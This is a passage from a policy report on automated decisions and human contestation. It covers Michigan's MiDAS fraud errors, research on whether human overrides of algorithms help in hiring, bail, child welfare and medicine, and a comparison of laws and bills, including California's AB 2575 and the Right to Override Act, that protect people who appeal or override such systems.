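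The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. Claimants had ten days to reply, but many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. MiDAS could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could collect from wages and tax refunds.

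The state later reviewed the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015, whether or not the claimant had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that staff had helped make. In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings were wrong, or 70%.

These percentages are much closer to an error rate than those for platforms or insurers, because the state did not wait for people to complain. They measure how many accusations of fraud were wrong, but leave out the claims that the software judged correctly without accusing anyone. Some people cleared of fraud may also still have been overpaid by mistake.

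MiDAS also shows the danger of treating a failure to appeal as evidence of guilt. Claimants normally had 30 days to appeal, but people who never saw the notice could not use that time. A fraud model trained in 2015 on the agency's files, with unchallenged findings counted as confirmed fraud, would have learned from thousands of cases wrongly labeled as fraud.

### The figures that would settle it

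To know whether appeals predict abuse, a platform needs to know how often flagged abusers appeal and how often wrongly flagged users do, which are the two appeal rates in the formula. It cannot get these rates from its ordinary records, because it learns that a flag was wrong mainly when somebody appeals.

Suppose the marketplace treats every flag that nobody overturned as correct, and its reviewers make no mistakes. In the second version of the example, its records will show 297 honest users, all of whom appealed, and 1,493 fraudsters, of whom 48% appealed. The records will count the 693 honest users who did not appeal as fraudsters, so appealing will look like evidence of innocence, although in that version it is evidence of guilt.

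A random sample would correct this. The marketplace could pick 500 flagged accounts at random, whether or not their owners appealed, and have investigators judge each one without telling them who had appealed. In the first version, they would find roughly 224 fraudsters and 276 honest users. The estimated appeal rates for the two groups would have margins of error of about 5 and 6 percentage points, easily small enough to tell 20% from 60%.

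The investigators would need better evidence than the original system had. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all apply the same mistaken reading of a rule, their agreement proves little. A platform would also have to repeat the investigation for different services, since sellers appealing a frozen payment may behave differently from people who have lost a holiday photograph, and after any change to the appeal form.

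Public bodies have collected data of this kind. The US Department of Labor's Denied Claims Accuracy programme checks samples of refused unemployment claims, and Agarwal and colleagues note that since 2001 it has kept records linking these checks to later appeals. The programme covers refusals in general, so it cannot show how people accused of fraud behave, but a platform could use the same design.

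EU law does not yet require platforms to publish separate appeal rates for correct and incorrect decisions. Platforms report complaints and their outcomes, but the quality of even those figures is in doubt. According to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission met the largest platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss inconsistencies in the data.

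## Do overrides improve decisions, and does monitoring suppress them?

In studies of hiring managers and bail judges, most made decisions worse when they overrode an algorithm. Child-welfare staff did better in a case where the software was using wrong data. There is less evidence about monitoring, but it suggests that people follow a recommendation more often when they expect to be blamed for rejecting it. Researchers have rarely separated this fear from other causes, such as lack of time.

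### Hiring managers and bail judges

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers in *Discretion in Hiring*. The firms gave their managers an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone and left a better-rated applicant for the same job unhired. Their data covered 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

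On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time. The median worker left after 99 days, so the difference is about a week. Losing that week is costly for firms that spend the first weeks of each job on paid training.

A manager who makes an exception may know something the test missed. To check this, the researchers compared applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired in a later month with the applicants chosen ahead of them. Green applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 12% longer. Green applicants who had lost out to a yellow one stayed only 4% longer, which could be chance. At the firms that measured output, the exceptions also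 did not seem to bring in faster workers.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have ignored the test. But the result held in months with at least as many green applicants as hires, when this is less likely to have happened.

Bail judges did even worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. Software estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges rejected about 12% of the recommendations to release and over half of the recommendations to detain.

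It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases almost at random:

1. Lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.
2. The people whom only lenient judges released therefore gave an idea of how those whom strict judges jailed would have behaved.
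3. With that estimate, the researchers could work out how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.
4. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so nobody looked bad merely for releasing more people.

The judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did worse than if they had decided at random.

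The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides. In the hiring study, managers who made more exceptions did get worse results, so the count was somewhat informative. An employer cannot know whether its own override counts are informative until it has checked the outcomes.

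The better judges seem to have used different information. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

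Bail is a hard test of human judgement because most of these judges knew little that the software did not. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A nurse at a bedside can know far more. Angelova and colleagues cite mixed evidence from medical research. Most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less than other people do, perhaps because doctors know when the guidelines do not fit.

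### Child-welfare staff and a software fault

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scores the risk in each case from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accident in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to find out whether staff had followed the wrong scores. They examined 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017 and recalculated the scores the software should have shown.

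Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results of family visits supported these choices, as social workers offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group but only 15% of those in the second. Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

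The researchers could not test why staff did so well, but they suggest two reasons. Staff could still look up the family's records, which were correct even when the software had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. People who start the job now may rely on the score more.

People may be the best available check on a system's data even if they are poor at forecasting. The bail judges were trying to predict behaviour better than a working algorithm, whereas the hotline staff had to notice when a score did not match the facts in front of them. Many of the faulty alerts that hospital staff complained about in their override comments were also mismatches of this sort.

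### Doctors and current AI

The hiring test and the bail software were simple by the standards of 2026. Newer research in medicine suggests that doctors risk both accepting bad advice from AI and rejecting good advice.

In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, to diagnose patients from six written cases. One group received ChatGPT advice with deliberate mistakes in three of the cases, and the other received advice without those mistakes. The first group's accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. These doctors overrode the advice too little, although nobody was threatening to punish them.

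*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett et al., 2026) argues that what clinicians tell an AI system can make its advice better or worse. If the system repeats a doctor's mistake, the log will record agreement even though the doctor did not get an independent second opinion.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on overrides, which it says earlier research has mostly tried to suppress or audit. The proposal concerns chronic illness, where a clinician with 200 heart-failure patients might receive new recommendations every day and see the results within weeks or months. Those results would indicate which overrides were right much better than a count of clicks would. But the data would be organised by clinician as well as by patient, so an employer could also use it to rank staff.

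Microsoft's latest results suggest that the average override may become less useful. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that the company's diagnostic system had outperformed generalist doctors on simulated cases. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. In more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

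If the doctors' mistakes on the difficult cases were unrelated to the system's, only the doctor would be right in about 6% of cases (0.36 × 0.17) and only the system in about 53% (0.83 × 0.64). A generalist who always preferred their own diagnosis would then replace nearly nine right answers with wrong ones for every wrong answer they corrected.

Real doctors do not override every answer they disagree with, and the study did not measure overrides. It also left out specialists and real patients, whom a doctor can examine. Microsoft plans to compare the system's assessments with physicians' assessments in a study at a Boston hospital. The physician Yesil (2026) writes in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* that further gains are likely because the underlying AI models account for most of the system's performance.

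A better system can make the same doctor's record look worse. Suppose a doctor always corrects half of a system's wrong answers and overrides 10% of its right ones. The hospital then installs a version that makes a quarter as many mistakes.

| In 1,000 cases | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the system | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong answers the doctor overrides | 100 | 25 |
| Right answers the doctor overrides | 80 | 95 |
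| Share of overrides that are right | 56% | 21% |

The doctor is as good at spotting mistakes as before, but there are fewer to spot. A manager who compared the two years without allowing for the upgrade might conclude that the doctor had become careless.

### What an override is worth

Even an override record that is mostly wrong can belong to someone who does more good than harm. Suppose 20% of a nurse's overrides are right, and each of those prevents a serious injury worth 50 units. Each wrong one costs 5 units, because a patient has to wait for a test. The average override then gains 6 units:

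0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 5 = 6

If the hospital judged her on accuracy alone, it would see only that she was wrong four times out of five. With these stakes, her overrides are worth having if more than about 9% (5 ÷ 55) of them are right. In general, the share of right overrides must exceed the loss from a wrong one divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one.

A wrong override can also do more harm than a right one prevents. Suppose a right override saves 5 units of inconvenience and a wrong one causes 50 units of harm, as might happen with warnings about severe allergies. The same nurse would then lose an average of 39 units per override, and would have to be right about 91% of the time to break even. A hospital therefore needs to know how much a right override saves and how much harm a wrong one causes before it can judge a nurse's record.

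Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis of bail judges with a measure that reflected the social cost of different kinds of misconduct, and found much the same result. Differences in the harm caused by misconduct therefore do not explain the judges' poor performance.

Under the first set of values, the doctor in the table still gains 775 units per 1,000 cases after the upgrade (25 × 50 − 95 × 5). If monitoring led the doctor to drop 60 wrong overrides and 5 right ones, the gain would rise to 825. If the doctor dropped 60 wrong ones and 10 right ones, the gain would fall to 575. A right override gains ten times what a wrong one loses, so monitoring helps only if it prevents more than ten wrong overrides for each right one it deters.

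### Polish job centres

Staff at Poland's job centres are the best-known example of people who could change a system's decisions but hardly ever did. From 2014 to 2019 the centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Part of the data came from an interview with fixed answers. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22, according to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

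Clerks could replace the profile with a different one, but official figures show that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. In a 2020 study, Kuziemski and Misuraca say this was because clerks had little time to consider the details, feared repercussions from their supervisors and regarded the process as objective. The figures do not separate these reasons, so the low rate cannot be used to measure how much fear discouraged overrides.

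The reform's purpose may also have discouraged clerks from changing profiles. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the reform's supporters presented the algorithm as a way to standardise assessments across the country, after critics had complained that clerks had too much discretion. A clerk who often changed profiles would have worked against that aim. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on the clerks' oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On that view, a promise not to punish clerks would have removed only one of several obstacles.

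The override rate may also understate how much clerks intervened. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that they still needed considerable discretion to use the software. A clerk who thought a jobseeker belonged in another profile could perhaps choose a different one of the 22 answers without an override appearing in the statistics. If an employer punishes visible disagreement, staff may enter false information into the system, which is worse than an override because nobody can learn from it.

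The unemployed people could not question or appeal their profile. In theory they had to consent to profiling, but those who refused lost their unemployed status and the related benefits, according to Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022).

### When people have to answer for their decisions

Holding people accountable can make them check a system more carefully. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, in which people performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes due to automation bias, the tendency to trust such aids too much.

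Participants in the experiment were held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, whereas naviHealth held case managers accountable for how closely patients' stays matched the software's prediction. People have a reason to look for the system's mistakes if they expect questions about accuracy, but a reason to ignore them if they expect questions about disagreeing with the system. The experiment therefore supports reviewing whether decisions were right, including decisions to accept the system's advice, but it doesn't support counting overrides.

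Requiring permission does not stop all overrides. In Allegheny County, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if the software had marked the investigation as mandatory. They still closed 34% of these cases, and 43% of those marked by mistake because of the fault. Staff and supervisors together were therefore more likely to override the software when it was wrong.

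The approval rule may still have prevented some good overrides. Among cases that would have received a correct mandatory mark, staff investigated 58% before the software arrived and 71% afterwards. Some of the increase probably came from the information in the score, and some from staff wanting to avoid the effort of asking a supervisor. To separate the two effects, the county would have needed a group of staff who saw the same scores but could close cases without approval.

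Elections also expose judges to scrutiny. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the judges detained more people without much visible benefit to the public.

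This is some of the best evidence that scrutiny suppresses overrides, because it compares periods of more and less scrutiny. But judges may have wanted to look tough to voters, whatever the software recommended. Scrutiny of bail decisions is also lopsided, because newspapers may report a crime by someone a judge released but have little to report when a judge jails someone who would not have committed one. An employer creates a similar imbalance if it investigates every override that ends badly but no bad decisions in which staff followed the software.

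Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found the reverse effect in Kentucky bail decisions, where algorithmic recommendations made judges more lenient. Albright compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations of lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even where the algorithm's risk predictions did not.

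Judges therefore seem to have responded to something besides the information about risk. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation protects a judge from blame, since a judge who follows it can point to the software if the defendant commits a crime. Someone who overrides a recommendation gives up that protection. An employer can thus discourage overrides without threatening discipline, by asking more questions when a decision goes against the software.

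### What surveys show about fear

Surveys of health workers and couriers provide little evidence of how often fear of reprisal stops people from contesting automated decisions. National Nurses United found that many nurses need permission to override AI, but a nurse may find asking tiresome without being afraid to do it. Sandra C., the Shipt courier Human Rights Watch interviewed, gave convenience rather than fear as her reason for not appealing.

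The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality has surveyed hospital staff on whether their mistakes are held against them. In 2018, an average of only 47% of answers were positive (meaning that mistakes were not held against staff), one of the lowest results in the survey. This suggests that many staff would be wary of a log with their names in it. But the survey covered errors in general and did not measure whether fear of blame had led anyone to follow bad advice from software.

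A hospital could measure the effect of monitoring by hiding the names on override records from managers on half its wards, chosen at random. Suppose each group of wards would make 100 overrides a month with names visible, and the anonymous wards make 130. Reviewers who did not know which group a chart came from could judge whether each override was right. If the anonymous wards had 10 more right overrides and 20 more wrong ones, the change would be worth 400 units at the values used above (10 × 50 − 20 × 5). If all 30 extra overrides were wrong, there would be a net loss of 150 units.

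### Why so few people appeal

Low appeal rates for denied insurance claims and banned AI accounts suggest that most people do not formally contest automated decisions. Fear is unlikely to explain most of the unappealed insurance denials, because patients have little obvious reason to think an insurer will punish them for appealing. Ignorance of their rights is a better-documented cause. In a survey published in 2024 by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, more than half of the people who had not challenged a medical bill they thought was wrong said they were not sure they had the right to. Others may never see the decision, as happened with many of Michigan's fraud notices.

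Effort also affects whether people appeal. TSPA has observed that many more people appeal when it takes one click, although the platform has the same power to punish them as it would with a longer form. For a patient who is ill, or a courier who could be earning money, challenging a decision may not be worth an afternoon spent collecting documents.

Some people see no reason to appeal, even when it is safe, because they expect to lose or believe that nobody will read the appeal. They can be wrong about their chances, since insurers reverse most of the Medicare Advantage denials that patients appeal.

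Changing the appeal form may not restore confidence in the system. For *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment in 2020. They showed people an unfavourable decision by a content moderation system and offered them different ways to appeal. None of the designs made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal at all. In their appeals, people objected to the decision, and also to the use of automation and the system's inconsistency, which a different form could not have fixed.

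The experiment measured opinions, so it does not show that appeals are useless. An appeal that restores a wrongly closed account is valuable even if the owner still distrusts the platform. The experiment also did not test whether people feared a penalty. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues later asked people from groups that had had problems with moderation to design something better (*Contestability For Content Moderation*, 2021). Their proposals included representation for users, clearer communication and more compassionate treatment. These would address the feeling that a company does as it likes more directly than a new text box would.

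A platform could measure how much the fear of being penalized deters appeals by sending 100,000 users who have lost a post or an account the same explanation of how to appeal. A random half of the messages would also promise that an appeal will never count against the user. Both groups would otherwise get the same information and the same form, so a difference in their appeal rates would come from the promise. If 3% of users without the promise and 4% of users with it appealed, the promise would have brought in about 500 more appeals.

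The platform should then compare how often the two groups won. If the extra appeals succeeded as often as the rest, fear had kept users from appealing mistaken decisions. If nearly all of them failed, the promise mostly added to the queue. If the promise didn't increase appeals, users might not have been afraid, or they might not have believed the promise.

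## Can the law protect contesters without protecting abuse?

People are more likely to believe a promise that contesting a decision will never count against them if a court can enforce it. Several laws already give this protection to borrowers and to people who work through apps. American nurses who override software have much less legal protection. A federal bill to protect them has been in a Senate committee since October 2025. California's governor vetoed a state bill in September 2026, after hospitals argued that it would prevent them from dealing with careless staff.

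Whether a law shelters carelessness depends largely on how it words the link between the contest and the penalty.

### "Solely", "because" and "contributing factor"

Employers often have more than one reason for dismissing someone. Suppose a hospital gives nurses a point for each override and each late arrival, and dismisses anyone who reaches ten points.

| | Overrides | Late arrivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
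| Nurse A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Nurse B | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Nurse C | 3 | 12 | 15 |

A ban on dismissal "based solely" on overrides protects only Nurse A, because lateness was part of the reason in the other two cases. A ban on dismissal "because" of overrides usually protects B as well, since American courts generally take it to cover a worker who would have kept her job if not for the override. Under a third kind of law, a nurse has to show only that the override was a contributing factor. All three can show that, but the hospital can still defeat C's claim by proving that it would have dismissed her for lateness anyway.

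The "because" and "contributing factor" tests give the same results when the points are on file but can give different results when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the hospital kept no points, and the evidence leaves a 60% chance that it would have dismissed B for lateness alone. Under the "because" test, B normally has to show that she would probably have kept her job, so she loses. Under the contributing-factor test in American whistleblower law, the hospital has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A 60% chance falls short of that, so B wins.

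In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a financial whistleblower did not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The ruling made the contributing-factor test more useful to workers. A similar rule for overrides would help a nurse whose manager bore her no ill will but dismissed her because of a score.

### Seven laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Who is protected | Protected acts | Link to the penalty | Who has to prove it | Remedy |
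|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US, in force) | Credit applicants | Good-faith use of consumer credit rights | "Because" | Applicant | Damages and legal costs |
| Platform Work Directive (EU, due in national law by 2 December 2026) | Platform workers, and staff who oversee platforms' systems | Complaints, requests for review, overrides by overseers | Dismissal or other adverse treatment for using the right or doing the job | For dismissals over the use of rights, the platform, once a worker shows facts that suggest the link | Set by each country |
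| SB 947 (California, from 1 July 2027) | Employees | Use of legal rights | A system must "predict and take adverse action" | The state | $500 per violation, and possibly more in court |
| Privacy rules on automated decisions (California, main duties from 1 January 2027) | Californians, including workers | Opt-outs, requests for information and other privacy rights | "Because" | The state | Fines |
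| Deactivation ordinance (Seattle, in force) | App-based workers | Declining offers, challenging a deactivation | Deactivation or retaliation | The company, if it acts within 90 days | Lost pay and penalties |
| Right to Override Act (US, not enacted) | Health professionals, including insurers' staff | Overrides | "Because", or contributing factor in complaints to the Labor Department | Mainly the employer in those complaints | Damages, reinstatement, penalties of up to $76,987 |
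| AB 2575 (California, vetoed) | Workers who provide direct patient care | Overriding or relying on a system | "Based solely" | Not specified | Orders and citations from the Labor Commissioner |

### Good faith in consumer credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating against an applicant for exercising in good faith a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. That Act includes the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so the ban protects someone who disputes an error on her credit file.

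The words "in good faith" keep the law from protecting abuse. A borrower who disputes five debts because she thinks they belong to someone with the same name keeps her protection even if one turns out to be hers. She would lose it if she disputed all the debts she knew she owed in the hope that a scorecard would overlook them.

A rejected applicant is also entitled to the specific reasons, which give her a starting point. If she wins in court, she can recover her losses, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But she normally has to prove that the lender rejected her because of the dispute, which is difficult if the lender's model used a proxy for disputes, such as recent contact with a credit bureau. The Act protects only rights under the listed statutes, and a customer who asks a bank to reconsider its own software's refusal may not be using any of them.

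### Platform workers in Europe and Seattle

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) covers couriers, drivers and others who find work through platforms. Many of its rules on automated systems apply whether or not the worker is an employee. An EU directive takes effect mainly through national law. If a country missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into its law, a courier there cannot normally enforce it against a private company, though national courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

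The directive gives appeals the clearest protection. A worker can ask the platform to review a decision to suspend her account or withhold her pay, and it must reply in writing within two weeks. The platform may not dismiss her for using this right. If she presents facts in court that suggest it did, the platform must prove it had another reason.

It also protects overrides, but only by people whom a platform puts in charge of overseeing its systems. They must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. This is close to what American nurses' unions have asked for, and it adds the job protection that Article 14 of the AI Act lacks. There is no explicit exception for careless overseers, but a platform could still argue that someone who reversed 500 suspensions without opening a file was not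 doing the job.

Refusals get less protection. Platforms must not process personal data to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union or taking collective action. This rule might not cover the booking score that Deliveroo used in Italy, which took points off for a missed shift without predicting anything. Riders penalised this way would still need to rely on discrimination law, as the Bologna unions did, or on a national ban on penalising refusals, such as the one Foodinho broke.

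Seattle's ordinance, which took effect in January 2025, bars companies from deactivating workers for declining offers, however many they decline. A company must normally give 14 days' notice of a deactivation, hand over the records behind it and let the worker challenge it. It may act immediately in cases of egregious misconduct, such as assault.

The ordinance mainly concerns access to the app. A courier who keeps her account but gets worse offers after declining several would have a harder case to make, so a scheme like DoorDash's Platinum status could probably continue.

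### California's rule on legal rights

GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the Californian law on automated decisions at work, which bars employers from using an automated system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". If a court reads the "and" literally, the ban covers only systems that do both. An employer would then break the law by using software to identify likely union organisers and cut their shifts, but might not break it by using software that lowers a worker's score after she complains, because that software predicts nothing. A court could also read the clause more broadly, as a ban on using software to punish workers for exercising their rights.

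The previous version, SB 7, would have gone further by restricting the use of AI to predict workers' behaviour, according to the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips. The governor vetoed it in 2025, and HR Dive reports that he objected to "overly broad restrictions" and to notification duties that applied to "even the most innocuous tools".

SB 947's rules on discipline and dismissal may give workers more practical help. An employer may not discipline or dismiss an employee based solely on an automated system. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, for example with a manager's evaluation, the employee's work or witness interviews. The employer must drop the system's output if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee written notice, and she can ask for a description of the data about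 her that the system used.

These rules suit cases in which the software has measured something wrongly. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes how Nicolle Pillion, who has a hoarse voice and answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, has struggled with software that scores her empathy. If Kaiser wanted to discipline an employee mainly over such a score, a reviewer could compare the score with the calls and find it misleading.

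The rules give less protection to someone who judges each recommendation on its merits and overrides some good advice as well as bad. SB 947 allows the reviewer to corroborate a result with the data that produced it. A reviewer could therefore confirm that a nurse followed only 62% of alerts by counting the same log entries again. The figure would be accurate, but nobody would have checked whether she was right to reject the other 38%. She could argue that the figure is misleading, but the law does not define "misleading".

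SB 947 also requires the employer to prove that it complied, but only with the rules on sole reliance and corroboration. An employer that the state accuses of punishing someone for using a legal right does not have to prove its compliance. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 20 people might owe $10,000. Prosecutors and the Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment law, can ask a court for more, including punitive damages. The text does not expressly allow workers to sue, and a union contract can waive the law altogether if it provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

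California's privacy rules remain in force alongside SB 947. From 1 January 2027 they apply to businesses that let software replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in important decisions about work, credit, housing, education or health care. The business must tell people in advance, explain how it used the system if they ask, and let them opt out. In many cases it can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to change the decision. The state's privacy law bars retaliation against people who use these rights, including independent contractors, whom SB 947 does not cover.

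A business can avoid the rules by keeping a manager genuinely involved in each decision. That may be good for the people affected, but the manager can then consult a score built from contest records without triggering the right to opt out. The privacy law applies mainly to for-profit businesses, and many hospitals are non-profit or public.

### The Right to Override Act

The most detailed protection for contest records is in the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), which Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced. It would require health employers to let professionals override a system whenever they judge at the time that doing so is appropriate for the patient, and it would bar employers from taking adverse action against them for it. The bill's definition of adverse action includes dismissal, a bad performance review, a worse schedule, a lost promotion and a "retaliatory investigation".

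It covers licensed professionals and people who decide on coverage for health insurers. naviHealth's case managers, whom the company reportedly pressed to follow a program's predictions, could well qualify. Any who are licensed nurses would qualify even if, as the company might argue, case managers do not decide on coverage.

The bill defines "override data" as "any data related to adherence to or deviation from" a system's outputs, including audit logs. An employer's policy would have to prohibit the sharing of such data about a named professional, or about a group small enough for people to work out who is in it. There are two exceptions:

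- telling a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in that patient's care;
- a civil, criminal or administrative case involving malpractice, negligence or any breach of the law.

The second exception also helps nurses. A nurse who sues over her dismissal could obtain her own override records, because the dismissal would be an alleged breach of the Act. Employers could still study how well the software performs. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would meet quarterly, and the employer would have to review staff feedback about outputs that need frequent overrides. This comes close to the view that organisations should keep and study contest records but not use them against individuals.

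The bill doesn't define "sharing." A personnel department that sends a nurse's overrides to her manager is clearly sharing them, but a manager who opens the log herself may not be. The bill's exceptions omit hospital peer review, in which clinicians judge a colleague's work. A safety team that noticed one doctor repeatedly dismissing valid kidney warnings might have to wait for a lawsuit before passing on the doctor's name, unless it could show the same problem from patients' charts.

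The definition probably leaves out overrides of locked drug cabinets, because such an override does not go against a prediction or recommendation. If so, hospitals could still use these overrides in Bluesight's drug-theft scores.

For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the contributing-factor test from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. It does not apply that test to workers' lawsuits, and the ban itself uses the word "because". A court might therefore require a nurse who sues to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not overridden the automated decision, while the Labor Department would require the hospital to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

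The remedies are much stronger than those in California's SB 947. The Labor Department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, about 154 times the California penalty, and ten times as much for repeat violations. A court could award up to three times the worker's losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each unlawful adverse action. It could also order the employer to take the worker back while the case continued. Employers could not use arbitration clauses to keep such cases out of court.

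The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

### How AB 2575 narrowed

California's AB 2575 began with wording close to the federal bill's. According to a California Legislature analysis, an early version protected workers who overrode a tool, or asked to, if they judged that overriding it was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. It separately protected workers who followed a tool their employer had approved.

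In April 2026 the bill's author agreed to several changes, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in a marked-up text. The changes limited the ban to retaliation "based solely" on a worker's override of a system or reliance on it. They removed the reference to a request to override, as well as a clause that would have stopped employers from using technology to replace or limit workers' professional judgement. They also added a sentence preserving the worker's duty to meet the standard of care.

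Removing requests from the wording may have mattered as much as adding "solely". Some nurses in the National Nurses United survey could not override AI without permission. If a nurse asked for permission, was refused and then got a poor review for asking, the new wording might not have protected her, because she had not overridden anything.

LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the Senate refused to pass the bill on 28 August, with 18 votes in favour, 10 against and 12 senators not voting. It needed 21 votes in the 40-member chamber. The Senate agreed to reconsider, and amended the bill again on the same day. Both chambers approved the amended bill on 31 August.

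The final text of AB 2575 added following the employer's written policies to the duties a worker would still have had. A hospital could have used this to defeat the protection by writing a policy against overrides, so the drafters excluded any policy that requires a worker to "accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" a system.

The word "solely" still let employers penalize a worker for overrides if they also had a genuine second reason, even a minor one. If Nurse B had been late four times, a hospital could lawfully dismiss her for her lateness and her overrides, even if the overrides were the main reason. The Labor Commissioner could consider evidence about the hospital's motives and, if the hospital had invented the lateness, reject that excuse, which would leave the overrides as the only reason.

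The final text also narrowed the definition of a covered system to AI that infers how to produce its output from the data it receives. This may exclude older alerts that follow a fixed rule. Many of the alerts that hospital staff have good reason to override work this way, including the faulty potassium warning in Boston. The federal bill covers algorithms based on clinical guidelines, so it would probably include fixed-rule alerts.

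### The hospitals' case against the bill

A coalition of hospitals, physicians, insurers and other health organisations opposed AB 2575 throughout. Its letter of 18 August, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), makes five main objections:

1. Workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review or supervision.
2. They could decide subjectively whether to use potentially life-saving information.
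3. A hospital would risk liability if it responded to a clinician's error with peer review or discipline.
4. Disclosure duties designed for modern AI would create pointless paperwork for older software.
5. The costs would fall hardest on hospitals that serve poor patients and have little money to spare.

The objection about disclosure was reasonable, but the version the legislature passed two weeks later contained no disclosure duties. Removing them also removed much of the cost to poorer hospitals.

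The first two objections fit the March wording better than the final wording, because the March version made protection depend on the worker's own view of what was appropriate. The final version still required her to meet the standard of care, and a hospital could discipline her if she fell below it.

The objection about peer review still has some force. A clinician who faced discipline after a bad override could complain to the Labor Commissioner, who could order temporary relief while investigating. Even a hospital that expected to win might hesitate to suspend a clinician if it thought it would have to reinstate her during the investigation. The bill set no deadline of its own for the decision. A hospital would have less to fear if it used the override only to choose which patients' charts to review, and reviewed them before disciplining anyone.

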